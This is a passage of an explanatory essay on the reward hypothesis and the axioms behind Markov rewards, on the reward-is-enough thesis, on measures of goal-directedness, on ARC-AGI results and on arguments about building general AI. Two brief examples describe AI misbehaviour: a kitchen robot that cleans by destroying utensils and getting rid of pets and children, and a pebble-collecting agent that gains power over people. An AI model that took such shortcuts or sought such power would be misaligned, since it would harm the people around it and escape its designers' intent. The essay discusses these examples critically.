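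*Independence* requires people to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Suppose the kettle fails half the time, and customers then get water instead. A customer who prefers tea to coffee must still order tea, because the water is equally likely either way. *Continuity* rules out infinitely large gaps in preference between outcomes. If the customer ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third, then some gamble between tea and juice must be exactly as good as coffee.

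Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that higher-ranked gambles always have higher average utility. The continuity axiom lets us find these numbers. Suppose tea is worth 1 and juice is worth 0. If the customer likes coffee exactly as much as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of juice, coffee is worth 0.7. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

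These axioms already let us write the goal as a reward. After each step, we give the agent a reward equal to the change in the utility of its history. If the utility rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the reward is 0.3. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, provided that the empty history has utility 0. But the reward for the same step may be 0.3 after one history and 0 after another, so whoever calculates it may have to remember everything that has happened.

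### A fifth axiom that removes the need for memory

Bowling and colleagues call their additional axiom *temporal γ-indifference*. Here t is a step (one observation and one action), and t·A is that step followed by the gamble A. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for any two gambles A and B, the difference in value between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the difference in value between A and B.

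A ranking contains no differences in value, only verdicts on which option is better, so the axiom has to express this through gambles. For all A and B, these two must be equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half. In an example where t is an hour's wait, A is a concert and B is a film, one coin toss gives either the concert after the wait or the film immediately. The other gives either the film after the wait or the concert immediately. The tosses differ only in which event the wait delays, and the axiom requires people to be indifferent between them. When γ(t) is 0.5, the wait halves the difference in value between the concert and the film, and the probability of the wait rises to two thirds in each gamble.

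The reward now follows in two lines. Write u for utility, let A be a single history h, and let B be the empty history, which is worth 0. Setting the utilities of the two gambles equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t) · 0 = u(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

If we call u(t), the utility of the step on its own, the reward r(t), this becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying this equation to each remaining step turns the value into a sum of discounted rewards. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.5 at every step, three steps with rewards of 2, 1 and 4 are worth 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.5. Each reward depends only on its own step, so it is a Markov reward.

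Conversely, any goal that has a Markov reward satisfies all five axioms, so the theorem is an "if and only if". This means that if a goal breaks even one axiom, no Markov reward reproduces its ranking, which the first direction alone would not prove. It also means that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, even if they didn't intend to.

The ranking also determines the discount, which programmers often choose for convenience. By the equation above, a step taken twice is worth 1 + γ(t) times as much as the same step taken once, so if that ratio is 1.9, γ(t) must be 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this relationship in an algorithm that builds the reward from a ranking, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

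### Goals that depend on the past, or on places the agent never goes

Under temporal γ-indifference, a past step can weaken or erase a preference about the future, but never reverse it. Many simple goals violate this condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with two states and two actions that must take a different action in each state.

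For example, a vacuum might alternate between the kitchen and the bedroom, with an owner who wants quiet mode in either room and powerful mode in the other. A Markov reward must assign a number to each of four events: quiet in the kitchen, powerful in the kitchen, quiet in the bedroom and powerful in the bedroom. The two acceptable policies together use each number once, and so do the two unacceptable policies, quiet everywhere and powerful everywhere. The two pairs therefore have the same combined score, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. This goal breaks temporal γ-indifference, because the mode the owner wants in the bedroom depends on what the vacuum did in the kitchen. The instruction "always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason.

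Abel and colleagues also give a steady-state example, in which the only acceptable policy never leaves the left-hand state but still prescribes an action for the right-hand one. Similarly, the owner might want the vacuum to stay in the kitchen, but to use quiet mode if it were ever in the bedroom. A vacuum that stays in the kitchen but would use powerful mode in the bedroom produces exactly the same histories, so no reward can separate the two. This goal satisfies all five axioms but violates the assumption that we rank policies by the histories they produce. Bowling and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that a goal that already prescribes every action leaves little to work out using intelligence. The defence is reasonable, but an owner who suspects that the bedroom door may one day be open has a reason to care what the vacuum would do there.

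Abel and colleagues estimated how often such failures happen. They generated 200 random tasks at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and defined each task as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm can determine whether a task has a suitable Markov reward and find one if it does. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

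### Constraints and risk

Some goals violate the older axioms. Suppose a courier firm wants to maximize its average earnings while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. The figures are adapted from an example by Bowling and colleagues.

| Plan | Average earnings | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 1 | −1 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 0.5 | 0 |

The firm prefers the coin toss to Rush because Rush violates the safety limit. If bad weather forces the courier to be careful half the time, whatever the plan, Rush averages 0.5 in earnings and 0 in safety, while the coin toss averages 0.25 and 0.5. Both plans are now within the limit, so the firm prefers Rush, which earns more. This reversal violates independence, since the weather affects both plans equally.

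The goal also violates continuity. The coin toss ranks first, Careful second and Rush last, so continuity requires some gamble between the coin toss and Rush to be exactly as good as Careful. But any chance of Rush pushes the average safety score below zero, which ranks the gamble below Careful. With no chance of Rush, the gamble is the coin toss, which ranks above Careful.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows why merging the two quantities into one reward by giving safety a weight fails. If a point of safety counts for less than half a point of earnings, Rush scores highest. If it counts for more, Careful does. At exactly half, all three plans tie, so no weight singles out the coin toss. A constrained goal sometimes requires randomness, but an ordinary Markov reward always has a best policy without it. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting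 for problems with constraints of this kind, although algorithms for a single reward are still useful if another program keeps adjusting the weights.

Goals that penalise variance raise a further problem, because the agent may need to remember what it has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses whichever amount it didn't receive first, its total is always 1. If the score is the average minus three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second, which requires memory, scores 1.

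Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding memory to the state. Memory lets a reward pick out the right policy in this example, but the goal also violates independence. A certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0, yet a coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. No reward can reproduce that ranking, however much memory is added to the state.

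Economists usually model caution differently, with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. This model satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If utility is the square root of the total, a certain 5 is worth about 2.2, and an even chance of 11 or nothing is worth about 1.7, although its average total is higher. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that no Markov reward can express any of the standard cautious utilities. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

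Their proof assumes the same discount at every step. If the discount can vary, as Bowling and colleagues allow, one of the standard utilities does have a Markov reward. Suppose a total of G points is worth 1 − 2^(−G), so each point closes half of the remaining gap to 1. A step that earns one point then gets a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and a step that earns nothing gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Two points are worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals 1 − 2^(−2).

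### Several objectives and incomparable values

A self-driving taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Defenders of a single reward say it can combine these objectives in a weighted sum. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighting rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Someone who wants a balance may choose (4, 4), but a weighted sum never ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

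Skalse and Abate showed that if a Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward can express the goal of maximising the lowest of several scores, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one score subject to a minimum on another.

These results are about rewards that reproduce the whole ranking of policies. It is much easier to write a reward that only has to make one policy the best. If that policy picks a fixed action in each state, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent follows it and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to the Legg–Hutter measure, which is meant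 to grade imperfect agents.

Strict priorities are another kind of multiple objective. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. This breaks the continuity axiom, because no gamble that includes the outcome can match a safe alternative. If we give up continuity and keep the other axioms, the reward becomes a list of numbers that we compare in order, as we compare words in a dictionary. In this case the list has two entries, so the agent first minimises the chance of the terrible outcome and considers ordinary reward only to break ties.

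Few people have priorities this strict. Anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny risk of death for a better dinner. For someone who does have such a priority, a very large penalty can lead to the same best policy in a single environment with finitely many states and actions. But smaller differences in risk require a larger penalty, so no finite penalty is large enough for every environment.

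Incomparable values are a more serious objection because they challenge completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives examples such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

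Being unable to compare two things is different from liking them equally. If someone likes two job offers equally, an extra £100 a year from either employer should decide the choice. If it wouldn't, the person does not rank the jobs as equal. A designer who writes a reward still has to set how much of one value is worth giving up for another. More information may not help, because the designer lacks a judgement about how much each value matters. Bowling and colleagues' theorem requires completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, although Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that utility theory can do without it.

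People also violate the independence axiom, especially when one option is certain. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals may be consistent even when their choices are not. This accounts for mistaken choices, but not for people who understand the axiom and still reject it.

### What more memory can repair

Defenders of the reward hypothesis have a good answer to the example of the vacuum that must use different modes in different rooms. If the state includes one extra bit recording the mode the vacuum last used in the kitchen, a Markov reward can favor the other mode in the bedroom.

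Researchers have developed this idea into *reward machines*, small programs that keep track of the parts of the past that affect the reward. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent has to carry ore to a market, where the reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The reward machine records which ore the agent has collected, so standard learning algorithms can handle the task. The paper extends reward machines to rewards with random noise. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to related work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

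The designer can also remember what is needed to calculate the reward, so the agent doesn't have to. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers who observe more than the agent does, calculate the reward from those observations and send the agent only the resulting number. The axioms then apply to how the designer ranks their own observations.

Rewards that depend on the past are harder to learn. With four possible observations and four possible actions, there are about a trillion histories of ten steps, and no agent could learn a separate reward for each. Such rewards are practical only if a short summary of the past is enough to determine them.

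Memory helps only with goals that give each individual history a value. "Keep the worse of your two scores as high as possible" is such a goal if it refers to the scores the agent actually gets, and the agent then needs only a record of both scores so far. If it refers to the average of each score across all possible histories, the value of one history depends on how the others would have turned out. The goal then violates independence, and no record of the actual past contains the missing information. The courier's safety limit and the variance penalty also apply to averages of this kind. Memory would be enough if the firm instead required each courier's actual record over a year to meet the limit, and gave failure a finite penalty.

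In the Legg–Hutter measure, the environment can base its reward on the entire history, and AIXI bases its actions on it too, so temporal γ-indifference doesn't restrict which goals the measure covers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do restrict them, excluding incomparable values, infinitely strict priorities and limits on averages. The measure still covers most everyday goals, such as winning a game or finishing a job on time.

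Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking. Halving every reward in an environment therefore leaves its goal unchanged. But the Legg–Hutter measure adds up rewards from different environments, so an environment with halved rewards counts for half as much at the same complexity. A goal's contribution to an agent's score therefore depends partly on the units chosen for its rewards, which the goal doesn't determine.

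### Goals about what could happen

An owner might tell a robot vacuum always to stay where it could get back to its charger, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal* because they concern what is possible as well as what happens, while an ordinary reward depends only on what happens.

In one flat, the owner can get round this by listing every place from which the vacuum can't reach the charger, such as the bottom of the stairs, and penalising it for going there. Skalse and Abate proved that in any one known environment, every modal goal can be written as an ordinary Markov reward. They also proved that no single reward works in all environments, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible. The list for the first flat would not protect the vacuum in a flat with a different staircase.

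Modal goals are useful when designers don't know exactly where an agent will work. A step that was harmless in the agent's training simulation may be dangerous in reality, so it is safer for the agent to keep away from places where an accident is possible than to avoid only the accidents that the simulation contains. Skalse and Abate outline how an agent could learn such goals, and researchers have built algorithms for some of them.

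The Legg–Hutter measure can include modal goals because each environment has its own reward. One environment can penalise the bottom of the stairs and another a balcony. But the agent sees only two unrelated sets of penalties and has to learn each from experience, whereas a person who understood the instruction could apply it in a new flat before anything went wrong.

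## Whether intelligent abilities follow from pursuing goals

A reward specifies what an agent should achieve, but not how. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that the necessary abilities follow from the goal. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as ways of maximising reward. Unlike the reward hypothesis, it concerns the abilities an agent needs to pursue a goal, so it could be true even if some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward.

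"Reward is enough" uses a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger as its main example. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It also has to bluff about those places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal of remembering things, because it would go hungry if it forgot where the nuts were.

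AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects in photographs for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues argue that a single goal explains why an animal has an ability, and that abilities learned for one goal already work together. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of them together and discovered new openings.

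### From perception to imitation

When researchers train a program to label photographs, every wrong label usually counts the same. For an animal, the danger of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. Looking also takes time and energy, and sometimes an animal has to act to perceive something, such as by hitting a nut with a rock to see if it breaks. A single reward accounts for all of this, because it favours looking as carefully as the situation warrants.

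Silver and colleagues argue that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has learned anything. But a person born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa may need to know about savannah and lions. No brain could be born with the knowledge for every possible life, so an agent has to learn and retain what its own life requires.

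Language brings rewards because an agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats better. By 2021, language models had learned grammar, summarising and dialogue by predicting text. Silver and colleagues doubted that prediction would be enough, because speakers usually want something, as a salesperson does, and because a new disease may call for conversations that nobody has written down.

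Researchers often define social skill by a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of the environment, so an agent that adapts to their behaviour can earn more reward than one that plays the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

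Generalisation follows from living in a varied world. A fruit-eating animal may find a new tree every day, suffer an injury or face a drought, and each time it has to apply what it learned earlier. Imitation is hard because a baby watching its mother doesn't know which muscles she is moving and must work out which of its own movements would have the same effect. People can even imitate without a teacher, as when somebody sees a log fallen across a stream and thinks of building a bridge.

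Legg and Hutter measure general intelligence across all computable environments, but Silver and colleagues think a single environment as rich as the natural world would be enough to produce it. They also think the choice of reward matters little. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might learn to study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and found a company. It would also gain power over people, which is one reason goal-seeking AI worries safety researchers.

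### Three separate claims

The argument combines three claims: that abilities such as memory help agents achieve goals, that we can define an ability by the goals it serves, and that training agents to maximise reward is a practical way to produce these abilities.

The claim that intelligent abilities are useful for pursuing goals is the safest, but it has limits. Glukhov (2022) observes in *Reward is not enough* that web-building spiders have poor eyesight because good eyes take a lot of resources to maintain and the spiders can rely on touch and vibration. A reward-maximising agent should therefore develop an ability only if its benefits justify the resources it needs.

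An agent may also find a shortcut that requires fewer abilities. Silver and colleagues write that a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness "must" develop language, to predict mess from conversations, and social intelligence, to encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov replies that the robot could destroy the utensils and get rid of the pets and children. It would still need to see and move, but it would have no use for conversation. Designers can forbid such shortcuts, but Glukhov points out that a new pet or toddler may require new rules, and that the intelligence behind those rules has to come from people.

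The definition claim has more trouble with motivation. A bored child may solve a page of pattern puzzles only because a teacher asked, while an equally able classmate leaves the page blank. If ability meant the reward achieved, the classmate would have no ability. It is better to define an ability by what somebody would achieve if they had a goal that required it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Tom Everitt and others that separates ability from motivation in AI systems. Researchers first measure what a system can do in controlled conditions, then calculate the best result it could achieve on a task with those abilities. If the system does worse than that, it isn't fully using its abilities.

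Curiosity and play are harder to fit to the hypothesis. A kitten chases string that it can't eat, and people read about distant galaxies that will never affect them. Silver and colleagues allow for internal rewards that help an animal learn and so survive in the long run, and pleasure in discovery could be one. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes simulated agents that get no reward for food or anything else. They try only to maximise the variety of their future actions and situations, and they seek food as a means to that end. Their behaviour looks goal-directed, but the paper also shows that a standard reinforcement-learning formula includes the quantity they maximise as a special case. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore call variety their reward.

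Glukhov objects to the same reasoning when economists apply it to people. Most innovators can expect to earn little or even lose money, so anyone who explains their persistence by reward has to count "calling" or "personal fulfillment" as rewards too. If every motive counts as a reward, no behaviour could contradict the definition claim.

Glukhov also calls the hypothesis a new form of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say their agents differ because they can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that behaviourists never denied internal states, only their importance, and that true intelligence requires foresight, as when an architect, unlike a bee, designs a structure mentally before building it. But foresight is compatible with maximising reward, since MC-AIXI searches possible futures before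 it acts.

### Whether one reward is a practical teacher

Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will become intelligent in practice, but they do not guarantee how much experience this would take.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but they doubt that it is enough for the other abilities. Besides the limits of weighted sums, they point to the need to relearn when priorities change. Suppose a robot vacuum receives one score that combines dust and noise. If a baby arrives and quiet becomes more important, the vacuum has to learn again from the new combined score. If it had learned about dust and noise from separate scores all along, it could combine them differently and adapt almost at once. They see a similar need for several objectives in conversation, where a speaker may want to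 persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust.

They also point out that animals pursue several objectives, including food, water, sex and company. Even salt involves separate signals from taste, digestion and the blood. Yet evolution, which produced these animals, selects only for reproductive success, and animals can serve that objective without knowing about it. The biological evidence therefore suggests that an efficient learner needs several internal rewards, but that a process with a single objective can produce such a learner.

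Glukhov also objects that maximising reward can improve a solution but never invent one. In one example, a sender repeats a message in case some copies fail. If each copy fails a tenth of the time, a lost message costs 100 and each copy costs 1, the average total cost is 11 with one copy, 3 with two and 3.1 with three. Trial and error can find that two is best. Glukhov argues that adjusting the number of copies would never lead to the idea of a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data that the receiver uses to repair errors, and that inventions are human creations.

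That last claim has not held up. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about covering the links of a network with loops. But the model had also learned from human writing, so its success does not show that reward alone would have been enough.

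### If every behaviour maximises some reward

We can describe any behaviour as maximising a reward by awarding 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for anything else. A stone then maximises the reward for lying still, and a student who fails an exam maximises the reward for giving those particular wrong answers. If this counts as maximising reward, we learn nothing about an agent from being told that it does so. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) similarly calls the reward-is-enough hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

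Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable reward can encode any behaviour, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities arise from rewards nobody chose for that purpose, as memory arises from hunger. To test this, researchers would have to fix a simple reward before seeing how the agent behaves. The hypothesis would fail this test if, for example, a capable learner rewarded for collecting pebbles spent years in a rich world and never learned to communicate. A defender could still blame the learning algorithm or the environment, so refuting the hypothesis would take many such failures.

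The word "goal-directed" needs a similar restriction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* proposes that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and look for a good move, whereas assuming that a stone wants to lie still doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already.

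MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The suspected goal is a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

First, we need a prediction of how a mouse with this goal would behave. Real mice make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill:

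p(action) = exp(β · u(action)) / Σ exp(β · u(a)), added up over every available action a

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, u is the average utility it brings, and β is how strongly the mouse favours better actions. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. This is the most random of all the behaviours that achieve a given average utility, so using it to predict the mouse's actions adds no other assumptions about the mouse.

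Next, we choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does and compare the result with guessing at random:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln p(action) − ln(1/n)

Here n is the number of available actions and ln is the natural logarithm. For this mouse, the best β is about 0.69, which predicts a move towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19.

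| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row, which always avoids the cheese, scores as high as the first mouse because the cheese predicts its movements just as well. A minus sign could distinguish the two. Doubling the utilities doesn't change any of the scores, because the best β halves.

MEG avoids the emptiness objection only if the utility depends on something other than the agent's own actions, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. If the utility could refer directly to the mouse's movements, any mouse with completely fixed habits would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. Another solution is to penalise complicated utility functions.

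The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent on a grid where wind could blow it off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the agent still acted optimally, but its score for seeking that target fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several problems with this approach. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that searches everywhere and a mouse that wanders at random both score zero for seeking cheese. A mouse that reliably finds the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything edible. Experimenters can swap the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. If two mice compete, the best move for each may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become infeasible. Rajcic and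 Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a model fits a system.

MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. MEG depends on that choice, much as the Legg–Hutter measure depends on the choice of reference machine. The result is still meaningful, because anyone who uses the same model of the 80% mouse's situation to ask whether it seeks this cheese will get 0.19.

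### Definitions based on learning and on lists of abilities

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge and experience. A program may play chess well because its designers gave it expert knowledge or millions of practice games, and neither shows that it could quickly learn another game. In a passage that Glukhov quotes, Chollet accepts performance on a task as a measure of success only when that task is all we want from the system. Similarly, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to the treatment of learning in AI research as a search that ends once the agent has found a solution, and they propose studying agents that keep adapting.

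Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the 2019 definition into practice. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule, then must apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the system in small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal, so it has to discover what counts as winning.

AI systems have improved rapidly on both kinds of test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Commercial models have done better, but their scores depend heavily on the software around them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9% with a special setup called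 a provider adapter (EconoTimes, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with such an adapter. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside an agent system called AVO.

Much of the difference seems to come from memory. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. Keeping one's own notes is a general ability that any person would use, so it seems fair to credit the whole system with the higher scores. A setup that contained hints about the games would be different, because it would give the system the kind of head start that Chollet wants to exclude.

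Cost matters too on Chollet's view. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the principle that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a system can do most jobs. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test based on real work tasks, so it was unclear whether the model met the company's economic definition of AGI.

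*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. The list comes from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and includes general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a particularly serious weakness in storing new long-term memories.

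Unlike a single measure of success, a list like this shows where a system is weak. But adding up the scores treats the abilities as independent. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would retain nothing it learned from one working day to the next. Abilities can also depend on one another, as in the ARC-AGI-3 results, where better memory greatly improved the models' success at reasoning. McCarthy's objection about repeating digits also applies to a list based on human psychology, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Silver and colleagues' approach avoids both problems by judging whether the abilities jointly achieve something, but it doesn't provide a ready-made test.

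### Prediction first, then reward

Language models are the most important test of these ideas so far. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it with rewards, for example for answers that people prefer or correct solutions to problems. The first stage alone gives models grammar, wide knowledge and some ability to reason, so these abilities can develop without rewards for acting in the world.

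Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis could reply that accurate prediction is itself a kind of reward, but this makes the hypothesis nearly empty again. A better reply is that people wrote the text while pursuing goals, and the model learned abilities that those goals had produced. This is plausible, but it weakens the method claim, because a system that can acquire abilities by predicting the work of others doesn't need to develop them all through its own trial and error.

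Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that prediction alone is not enough for goal-oriented intelligence, because it provides no principle for choosing actions. They also expected systems that learn only from existing data to struggle to find new solutions. For example, many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show a system how to build a nut harvester. Developers add reward training after prediction training, which fits the first point. Recent mathematical proofs produced by models show that models can go beyond their data, but those models had both kinds of training, so the proofs don't show how much each contributed.

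In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and judges prediction the most promising. But Chen finds that prediction alone doesn't explain how an agent benefits from what it foresees, so Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions. These two parts correspond roughly to the two stages of training.

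Whether the trained model pursues goals is a further question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a target square in simple mazes. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time.

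The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the target and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It may have learned from human writing that keys are usually worth having, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

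Arghal and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Some wrong moves may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the target, a difference that is hard to detect from behaviour alone.

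## Arguments that general AI can or cannot be built

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so arguments about whether engineers can build another usually start from it. Optimists point out that evolution produced the brain without any engineers. Some critics reply that matching it would take far too long or require knowledge that nobody can obtain. Others think today's methods lack something essential.

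### Brains, physics and evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends human-level AI with one argument from the brain and another from evolution. Together they have four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system that produces general intelligence.
2. Physics is computable enough for a machine to match the brain's behaviour.
3. Evolution produced the brain without any foresight.
4. Engineers, who have foresight, can find a working design much faster than evolution did.

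The first two premises imply only that general AI is possible, and both could be true even if building it took a million years. The third makes the task look easier, because it means that a blind process can find a design. Only the fourth concerns timing, and it gives no specific year. The conclusion is that human-level AI will exist "before long", which means within centuries. In 2010, Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

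Some critics reject premise 2. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem on the limits of mathematical proof that people surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits unusual physics, engineers could build a device that does too. John Searle objected that a perfect simulation of a brain might still understand nothing, but this doesn't matter if we judge intelligence by behaviour, and all the usual thresholds for general AI are based on behaviour. Premise 2 would be much harder to defend if a non-physical mind controlled the body, but there is little evidence for that.

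Premise 4 is harder to support. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) lists several ways in which evolution was an inefficient method of producing intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune systems that could keep up with parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. In dangerous places, selection hardly favoured intelligence at all, because animals died before they could benefit from what they learned. Engineers could avoid all of these inefficiencies, but nobody knows how much computation that would save. Shulman and Bostrom thought it might reduce the amount needed by a factor of 10^5 or of 10^25. Without a very large reduction, simulating evolution would need far more computing power than anyone could expect to have this century.

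In a looser version of the evolutionary argument, a problem that evolution could solve without foresight shouldn't be extremely hard for engineers. This version needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems, and anyone confident enough of that has little need for the evolutionary argument.

### Whether evolution was lucky

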